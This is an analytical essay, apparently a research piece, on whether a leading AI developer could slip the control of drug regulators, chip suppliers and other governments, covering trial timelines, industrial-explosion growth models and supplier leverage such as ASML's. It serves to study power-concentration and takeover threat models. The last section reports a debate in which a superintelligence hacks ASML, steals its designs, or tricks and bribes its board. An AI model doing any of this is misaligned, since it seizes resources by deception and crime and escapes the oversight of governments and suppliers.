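So Amodei is right that better drugs can need far fewer patients to prove that they work. The 35 percent row describes a real drug, Takeda's zasocitinib. It completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of psoriasis patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for an older rival, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). By the formula, 62 patients per group would have been enough to show this difference, but Takeda's trials were much larger, with results from nearly 3,000 patients.

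One reason to test so many people is safety. If a drug seriously harms one person in a thousand, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, no matter how well the drug works.

Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a trial. Suppose 2 percent of patients break a bone each year and a new drug halves the risk. A three-year trial needs about 750 patients in each group, and a one-year trial needs about 2,300. A rich developer could pay for the larger trial and finish two years sooner. But if the drug takes two years to strengthen bones, a one-year trial will show very little, no matter how many people join. Nor will it reveal much about side effects that take years to appear.

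The COVID vaccines were an unusually favourable case. The virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and control groups. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, a blog post from a company that sells AI research tools, points out that the American programme took 210 days and cost more than $10 billion, even with fifteen years of earlier work to build on.

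Amodei's one-year timeline is plausible for a disease like psoriasis. Three consecutive 16-week trials would take 48 weeks if recruitment were instant and there were no gaps between trials, though the FDA would still need time to review the results. A one-year timeline is much less plausible for osteoporosis, and a drug against ageing might need decades of follow-up.

Teslo's osteoporosis example shows that drugs with a high chance of success can still need long trials, but Amodei's argument is about drugs with much larger effects. Teslo also argues that the cost of these trials, $500 million to $1 billion, deters investors. That cost would matter much less to a leading AI developer, since $1 billion is about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic owes within a year for computing and other purchases.

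The best hope for faster trials in slow-progressing diseases is a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density can for fractures. AI could help find such signs by analysing old trials. But qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, poor funding and a slow regulatory process more than the science. Governments could fix much of these problems if they wanted to.

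### How AI-designed drugs have fared

AI has so far improved the early stages most. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research, reports that 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had passed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with historical rates of 40 to 65 percent. About 40 percent passed Phase 2, which is normal. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found a similar pattern at small drug companies. Their AI-assisted drugs had a 75 percent success rate in Phase 1 but did no better than other drugs in Phase 2.

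One explanation, from *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that AI is good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is mostly what Phase 1 tests. Phase 2 depends on whether the drug targets the right biological cause of the disease, which is much harder to know. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* say the Phase 1 results may also overstate AI's ability, because most of these drugs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

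A higher Phase 1 success rate would help only modestly. At the FDA's rates for the later phases, raising Phase 1 success from 70 to 88 percent would increase a drug's overall chance of success from about 6 to 8 percent.

There have been some prominent failures. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after a setback with its lead drug. Insilico Medicine has done better with rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose its biological target and its molecule, and the company took under 30 months to reach Phase 1. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, about four and a half years after Phase 1 began. The work before the trials was fast, but the trials have moved at a fairly ordinary pace.

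No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Zasocitinib is the closest, with a decision due in March 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers used machine learning alongside physics-based simulation and there is no agreed standard for the term.

### What regulators have done to speed things up

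Several governments are trying to speed up drug development. In 2025 the FDA began using AI in its own reviews and introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision in one to two months. China created a 30-working-day review for applications to start trials of certain innovative drugs, half the usual limit. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones.

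None of this has yet shortened the whole process, which got longer in 2025. Faster reviews can save months, but the larger delays come from recruiting patients, following them up and preparing the next trial.

These differences between countries give a developer a choice of regulators. Of the 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, 30 were launched only in China. A developer that met resistance in Washington could run early trials in Australia and seek its first approval in China or the Gulf. It would still need FDA approval to sell in the United States, because each regulator controls its own market.

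### What a refusal would stop

The FDA can block a trial, halt one that has begun, or keep a drug off the American market. Losing that market would cost a leading AI developer much less than it would cost a drug company, at least at first. Some analysts think the drug zasocitinib could eventually earn $5 billion a year, which is about a ninth of Anthropic's current annualized revenue, none of which comes from selling drugs. Cures for several major diseases would be worth far more, but the developer would have to wait years for most of that money.

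Medical regulators also have no authority over most of the things that could make a developer dangerous. A company doesn't need the FDA's approval to train a model, design a weapon or run robots in its own factory. The first ending of *AI 2027* involves a bioweapon, which would not go through medical approval.

The FDA also could not easily use a drug application to change how a developer behaves elsewhere. The agency's job is to judge whether the drug is safe and effective. If it rejected a good drug because the applicant was training a risky model, the applicant would probably sue and win, much as Anthropic did against the Pentagon's broadest ban.

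Clinical trials do limit what a developer can learn about the human body. Teslo points out that AI models for drug design are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Better models need data from human trials, so slow trials delay the next generation of drugs as well as the current one. This limits progress in medicine, though not in robotics or chip design.

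Slow trials mainly harm sick people. A government that kept trials slow in the hope of restraining an AI developer would hold back the most beneficial use of the technology while barely limiting the dangerous ones.

### When the developer has the cure

Drug approval gives governments some leverage over the developer, but the promise of new medicines may give the developer more leverage over them. If a drug would prevent 120,000 deaths a year, each month of delay would mean 10,000 more deaths, and patients' families would blame the regulator. A regulator can sometimes resist that pressure for one drug, but resisting it for fifty would be harder.

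In his interview with Patel, Amodei worried that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". He wants a simpler process for drugs whose benefits are obvious, which is reasonable on medical grounds, and Teslo also wants less regulatory friction. Amodei also argued that regulators in rich countries struggle to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. His example was American chip sales to China, which continue although he thinks the case against them is very clear. If he is right, cures will probably get through the approval process, but the controls on chips and data centres that might restrain a developer are vulnerable to the same pressure.

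OpenAI has used the promise of cures to argue for more computing. In its April 2026 paper on the life sciences, the company asks governments to invest in AI infrastructure, speed up permits for large computing sites, and expand laboratories and trial capacity. The request has some merit because AI drug research needs computing power, but a developer can use the same data centre to train a more powerful model. A county that refused a permit because of electricity bills might be accused of delaying a cure for cancer.

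A developer could also bargain directly with a country, offering early access to a treatment in return for land, electricity or lighter inspections. A country that refused would be left with the medicine it already had, which would look worse as the new treatments improved. Smaller countries with few laboratories of their own would be in the weakest bargaining position.

Openly threatening to withhold a cure would be riskier, because it would turn the public against the developer, and a government could override the patent and let other companies make the drug. Chemists can often copy a pill once it is on sale, but customers who use an AI model over the internet never receive a copy of it. So the developer's leverage would come mainly from treatments it had not yet released and from being the only company able to discover the next ones.

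## How fast could automated factories and robots multiply?

Factories can't multiply quickly today because each new one needs people to run it. If a country doubled its lathes but not its machinists, many of the lathes would sit idle. If robots could do all the work, factories could make the workers as well as the machines, and no clinical trial would be needed before using a robot to build another. How quickly factories could then multiply affects how long a leading developer would need other people's factories, though the developer might not own the new ones.

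### Three stages

Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that could together reproduce the whole network, though no single robot would copy itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect the network to develop in three stages.

First, AI directs human workers. This might raise physical output about tenfold, and Forethought thinks it could do so within a few years. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and growth compounds, since each batch of robots helps to make the next. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines so small that they can copy themselves very fast. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or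 weeks as a rough limit on doubling time. These examples show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could design a machine that copies itself that fast and also makes industrial equipment such as lathes.

### A doubling time of about a year

For the start of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories are worth with what they make:

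doubling time ≈ value of the capital / value it produces in a year

American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought writes "billions" but must mean trillions, since American companies own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures.) At that rate, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to produce as much value as its physical capital is worth.

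This calculation makes doubling look too fast by ignoring the cost of labour, which is roughly half the cost of making capital goods. Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for that. They also guess that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. But the calculation also leaves out a lot of the capital that would have to double, because manufacturers don't dig their own ore or generate most of their own electricity.

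Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would produce $240,000 of value a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks. Allowing for construction time raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers bring it back to about one. Elsewhere in the same note the estimate is "a few years", so the one-year figure is very rough.

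Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and ten times, and Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five doublings for robots. If costs halved every three doublings, and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The stock of robots would be 8 times as large after three years and 512 times as large after five and a quarter. A single component whose cost didn't fall could prevent this acceleration.

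### An economy that copies itself

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. The series uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. Binder uses these data to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

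An imaginary economy with two industries shows the idea. One machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in a workshop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in the mills and 50 in the workshops:

50 × 10 = 500 tonnes of steel, enough for 50 new machines

50 new machines − 10 worn out = 40 more machines

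The Von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.4 a year. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7 years. Any other split would give slower growth, because some steel or some workshops would go unused.

With hundreds of industries, the condition becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, A holds the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace and B the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. Binder looks for the largest growth rate g that some mix of industries can sustain.

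Technology stays as it is today, except that robots and AI replace all human labour. The table shows the result for plants that run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds a complication to the ones above it:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
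| Mining gets harder and clean power replaces fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to enter use, buildings six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots make up only 1.4 percent of this economy's output, and data centres 0.5 percent. Construction makes up about 20 percent, compared with 5 percent today, and machinery 17 percent, compared with 1 percent. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time, before accounting for mining costs and delays, would rise only from about 11 months to 18.

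Most raw materials wouldn't slow growth much either. The quality of copper ore would steadily fall, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is the exception, because there is enough to build about one more copy of today's capital stock but nowhere near enough for four. Binder therefore also models economies that run entirely on electricity. Before accounting for construction delays, an economy with solar panels and four-hour batteries at 2030 prices grows at 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 for one that keeps burning fossil fuels.

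### Why the first doubling is slow

The growth rate of 0.59 applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has few factories that make machines for other factories.

Suppose 70 of the 100 machines in the imaginary economy make shoes, and people won't accept fewer shoes. The mills have 15 machines and the workshops have the other 15. Together they make 15 new machines a year, but 10 of those replace worn-out ones, so the economy gains only 5. If every extra machine goes to the mills and workshops, the total number of machines takes about five and a half years to double. The next doubling takes about two and a half years, and the one after that about two.

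Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports the same pattern for the real American economy. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because so little of it exists today. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Under different assumptions about saving and construction delays, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years in the most plausible cases. The model leaves out today's queues for turbines and transformers, which could lengthen that time.

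Tearing down offices and shops for their parts would save a few months at most. The boom wouldn't need the whole country's support, though. In a simpler version of the calculation, the economy still doubles in about twelve years if investors put just 0.1 percent of national output into the automated sector each year.

Binder warns that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, but this is true only once the economy is growing at full speed. A head start gives a much smaller advantage at the beginning. After two years, the shoe-making economy has only 15 percent more machines than it started with, although its capacity to make new machines, which would matter more in an arms race, has grown by half. A laggard that began two years late would still have a reasonable chance of catching up if it could speed up its own transition, or if somebody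 held the leader back during those first years.

### Factories without people

American production methods suit an economy where workers are expensive and have to be on site. Binder finds that growth would be considerably faster if those methods changed. His central estimate, which assumes no new inventions, is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Part of the gain comes from eliminating things that automated firms wouldn't need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this part. It alone brings the doubling time to a little over nine months if construction is as fast as anyone has shown it can be. AI could also run the average plant more like the best ones. Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend most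 of its life as a negligible share of the total.

Automated factories could also multiply faster by returning to old production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less equipment for each ton of steel, so it would be more economical once labour was nearly free. Since then, American industry has replaced workers with machines, and the rate at which its equipment could reproduce itself has more than halved.

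These results are less reliable than the 1.2-year figure. The limits on how cheaply companies could build each type of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The faster estimates also assume no regulatory delays in construction. A government that required permits and inspections could slow this economy considerably, because a given delay holds back growth more when everything else is growing quickly.

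### Building the first robots

Binder starts with full automation, but human-run factories would first have to build millions of robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a more reliable guide to how fast production could grow. Manufacturers made 81,000 of them in 2025, and production has been doubling every ten months.

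To see what a sudden surge in demand might do, Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
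| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, yearly growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. But wartime governments got this growth partly by taking factories from other uses. Carmakers, for example, switched from cars to military vehicles. So the record is good evidence that robot production could double in months for a few years, but not that a whole economy could double every year. The rubber industry also took four years to build up from near zero, even with enormous government spending.

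The first limit is the time it takes to build factories. If money were not a constraint, a Chinese company could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months, while a Western one would usually need two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, which is not many for a large country.

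The tightest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, one of the main types, and a humanoid needs six of them:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times current production, assuming nobody else gets any. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. But manufacturers can expand. Reducers don't require a clean room, and they need accuracy in micrometres, whereas chips need it in nanometres.

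If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A robot that works around the clock covers the hours of about four full-time workers, so if the robots were as capable as people, making 10 million a year would be like adding 40 million workers annually. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots, and assume ordinary human managers are in charge. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in existence after about four years, which is broadly consistent with their estimates.

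China is in the best position to start. Its suppliers, robot makers and customers are close together, and they can test and change designs faster than the Japanese companies that have long made precision reducers. The Chinese company Unitree sells about 40 percent of the world's four-legged robots. It also sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, according to Binder. A leading developer in China could therefore move into physical production sooner than an American one. An American leader would probably want Chinese reducers and motor magnets in the early years. But China has much less control over reducers than ASML has over EUV machines, because Japanese firms already make reducers and a determined buyer could have new factories within two or three years.

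### What the models leave out

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the results depend so much on the assumptions.

The biggest assumption is that machines can do everything. Binder replies that a few exceptions wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran out. A contributor to *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that the machines need to reproduce only an industrial core much smaller than the whole economy. That core needs machine tools, wire, sheet metal and electric motors, but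 not services such as hairdressing. Binder's reply is good so long as the freed workers can do the remaining task. If the task took ten years to learn, the economy would be short of people long before it had grown 20-fold.

The models also assume that one planner controls all the country's factories. In the fast case, that planner runs every plant day and night and sends nearly all new output to the industries that grow fastest. Competition could push real owners in that direction, since anyone who reinvested less would fall behind. But a machine-tool company would still want a leading AI developer to pay for its machines, and might prefer to sell them to somebody else.

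The most serious gap in Binder's model for judging whether suppliers could restrain a leader is its treatment of trade. Its growth rate is for a closed economy, but the tables count the goods that American industry buys wherever they came from, and the model assumes that American factories could make all of them at about the same cost. It therefore treats an EUV machine as an ordinary machinery purchase, and dysprosium, a rare earth that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar, as a mining cost. The version that models the transition lets existing trade continue.

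The model can't be used to predict what would happen if Taiwan or China refused to sell. In the model, robots and data centres make up about 2 percent of output, so they are cheap, but they could still be hard to replace. Without chips, the robots could not operate and the rest of the economy would have no workers. TSMC's experience in Arizona also suggests that six months is a very optimistic average delay for chip factories.

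A chip embargo might still come too late. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a server with eight current chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers. At that rate, a million chips could direct robots doing the work of 16 million people, and the largest developers already have access to more than a million. The amount of computing needed to match a human brain's work is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, so the true number of workers could be far lower or higher. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the leader would have enough chips to start expanding its robot workforce, and its suppliers of machine tools, metals and power equipment might have more leverage than its chip suppliers.

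### Why many economists expect much slower growth

A growth rate of 0.59 a year means that output rises by 80 percent in twelve months. Few economists expect growth that fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked 69 leading economists to imagine that by 2030 robots could do every task in autonomous factories and AI could run companies as well as a good chief executive. Their median forecast for American growth in that world was 3.5 percent a year by 2050, a rate that doubles an economy in 20 years, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

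The economists pointed out that power plants and robot factories take years to build, that businesses took decades to get much out of electricity and computers, and that no rich country has sustained growth above 10 percent. But delays of a few years can't explain a forecast for 2050. Binder's model includes delays, and the economy in it still grows many times over within a decade. Binder suspects that most economists don't believe in full automation. The survey is partial evidence against that, because it asked them to assume something close to full automation.

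Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, while the economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at their prices. If robots made steel and cars almost free, output of those goods could multiply while GDP rose much less, because people would spend most of their money on whatever was still scarce. Physical output is the better measure for a government worried about weapons and factories.

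The strongest theoretical case for slow growth comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Kellogg economist of the same surname.) Their "weak links" work like the bottlenecks in the Kellogg model of research, but across the whole economy. If AI became unlimitedly productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

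(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ, here the ease of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 and put cognitive work at a third of the economy. Under these values, automating all cognitive work perfectly would raise output by only 18 percent.

This result depends heavily on nothing else changing. If the people who used to do cognitive work moved into manual jobs and doubled the manual workforce, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is still modest, because the amount of machinery hasn't changed. We should expect roughly this gain before robots arrive, so we shouldn't assume that an intelligence explosion would quickly make the physical economy explode too.

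Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up further automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means that the model has broken down. The results depend partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated in the past, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

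Critics mostly object that the past is a poor guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them up, whereas in the model new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern. The model also leaves out digital workers that can multiply and AI that improves itself. The blog Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts the model's fastest scenario at 13 percent growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner. Economists don't all agree either. A survey of research in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

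The two sides are closer than their numbers suggest. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes once machines can do every task, and Binder accepts that it doesn't while people remain essential and scarce. They disagree about when machines will be able to do the last tasks, and no economic model can settle that. Many of the tasks that seem likely to stay human longest, such as running a kindergarten, have nothing to do with making machines, but some do, such as rewiring an old building, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples. Robots that could do that kind of work reliably would be much better evidence of a coming industrial explosion than another jump in AI's coding ability.

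Slow growth wouldn't necessarily keep a leading developer under control. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers forward, because an attacker can do a lot of damage by breaking just one link. An AI that excels at software could help someone hack the financial system long before robots double steel output.

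## Could a leading developer buy, bypass or outgrow its suppliers?

A developer that relies on ASML's machines or other companies' factories could try to end that dependence by buying the supplier, making the product itself, or building so much industry of its own that it needed little from the rest of the world. The last option is the most extreme, and Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought gives the fullest argument that someone might manage it.

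### Could a country outgrow the world?

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could, without war, end up producing nearly everything just by growing faster. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large, but if growth keeps speeding up, the lead widens.

Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent bigger than the follower's and both follow the same growth path. At today's growth of 3 percent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. The lead stays at 14 years, but once economies double every two years, it amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

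This assumes that each country grows independently. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, stopped trading, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that level. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. A similar rise would change the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of the total. But Britain's rise took four centuries and is a weak precedent for a country that starts at 25 percent. It is easier to imagine a coalition passing half, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce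 about that much.

No country makes everything it needs, either. If America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would recover its lost output in 1.6 doublings, which would take 19 months if output doubles yearly and seven weeks if it doubles monthly. With such a good fallback, it might get a favourable trade deal without having to stop trading.

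This argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and relies heavily on foreign chips, so that a break cuts its output to a third while the others keep two thirds of theirs. Its share falls to 43 percent, and the others can outgrow it. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, in which the leader's growth slows for a while but its output never falls.

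### How fast would technology spread?

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. The mere announcement of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build. Robots would be even harder to keep secret, because anyone who bought one could take it apart.

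The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers, and many of the new robots would be built abroad. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies badly wanted to make. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out together to outgrow authoritarian countries. A single company that did everything itself could prevent the spread more easily, because it could decline the sales.

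Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disputed this in the comments on the essay. He argued that if the leader's technology were advancing a hundred times as fast as normal, foreign engineers working at human speed would still need months to work out how a robot was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying about as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that an AI six months behind would be far too slow, estimating from *AI 2027* that the gap in research speed might be a hundredfold.

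I think Kokotajlo is right about the months when the gap is widest, and Davidson is right about what happens afterwards. A software intelligence explosion has to slow down eventually, and then the laggard's AI becomes nearly as good as the leader's. Germany or China could catch up if the industrial explosion still has years to run at that point, but not if it has only months.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that even gradual AI progress could let one project dominate, though Kokotajlo later decided that the argument contained a big mistake. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a dilemma for any leader. Others can learn from the innovations it sells, but if it hoards them, it gives up income and may lose to a rival that sells.

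A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still be unable to rule it. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's or North Korea's, but both can still deter the United States with nuclear weapons. A big enough technological lead might overcome that deterrent. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's output could be equivalent to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If so, a leader could become dangerous well before it produced most of the world's goods.

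### When do early leads last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, models the gaps between a leading bloc and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Copying and investment by the follower tend to close each gap. But the gaps also widen one another, because using AI generates data that improves it, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

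When hardware limits how much AI a bloc can use, a lead that would otherwise shrink will grow if

β × μ > λₓ × (λₕ + μ).

Here β is how strongly use improves the AI, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. The rates at which the gaps in AI quality and hardware change by themselves are λₓ and λₕ, which are negative when the gaps shrink. In one of Sytsma's examples, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05, and both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.15 a year:

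0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010

−0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015

The left side is smaller, so the lead stays within bounds. If μ rises to 0.07, the left side becomes 0.014 and the right side 0.012, and the lead grows without bound. A fairly small change in μ, which measures how easily the leader can turn money into hardware, therefore changes the outcome. Suppliers control μ, because a leader that can't buy chips or machines has a low μ however rich it is.

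Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 percent of those cases, better AI was directly speeding up AI progress. A blog summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap by that route and 14.5 years by slower accumulation.

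The "about half" figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that roughly five eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. About 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. The model is much better evidence of how much this assumption matters than of how likely it is to be true.

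Sytsma also tested responses by the follower once the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. The strongest response combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and construction. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. Cutting off supplies therefore looks much more effective against a leader that is pulling ahead by reinvesting its income than against one whose AI is improving itself.

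But the model includes only two blocs, so it does not account for a company like ASML, which could choose whether to help the leader or the follower.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to manage this than a country. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else and then outbidding its rivals for chips. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before another developer caught up.

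Since it couldn't buy its way past the world's $400 trillion, it would have to make its own capital multiply. If it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months, as Davidson supposes, the result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
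| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The last column assumes that everyone else's capital stays constant. If their capital also doubled every year, a company with yearly doublings would never pass them. Even if its factories doubled every four to eight months, as in Binder's central estimate, the company would end up far behind them.

Davidson's reason for stopping the clock when rivals catch up is that factories improve with practice. If those rivals had equally good AI and more factories, they would build more in the next doubling, learn more from it, and then grow faster as well as being larger.

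Davidson later took a more favourable view of the company's chances, counting from the end of the software intelligence explosion, when the company has had longer to experiment with robots. In the comments he described the version he now considered most plausible, though he said he would still bet against it. In that version the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital, with the number of robots doubling in a month at first and then faster. If every doubling took a month, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months. If the doubling time fell steadily, halving with every three doublings, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months.

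The $400 trillion target may also be too high, because it includes many buildings and machines that would be little use for making robots. If only a tenth of it were useful, the company would need 5.3 doublings instead of 8.6. But $250 billion of factories is a lot for a software company to acquire quickly, and any government would notice. Davidson expects the company's own government to have very strong security reasons to step in, because factories that make robots can also make weapons.

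### The argument about ASML

All of this assumes that the company can get its first factories working, which it would want help with from firms that already know how. Davidson raised this problem in the same comments, and he and Kokotajlo debated it using the example of ASML and OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer in *AI 2027*.

Suppose OpenBrain is first to develop superintelligence. Its AI and ASML's knowledge could together produce a much better machine for printing chips. Davidson asked who would get the profits. ASML has a monopoly, and if it doesn't like OpenBrain's offer, it can wait six months and work with the lagging developer instead. So it might demand such a large share of the gains that OpenBrain could no longer outgrow everyone else. If OpenBrain tried to manage without ASML, the lagging developer could team up with ASML and narrow OpenBrain's lead.

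Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would find a way round ASML. It could buy the company, or hack it and steal its designs. It could offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply OpenBrain instead, and build its own machines in less than six months. Or it could hire away employees, lobby, and trick or bribe the board. He added that ASML is about the best example for the other side, since robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing are much less monopolised.

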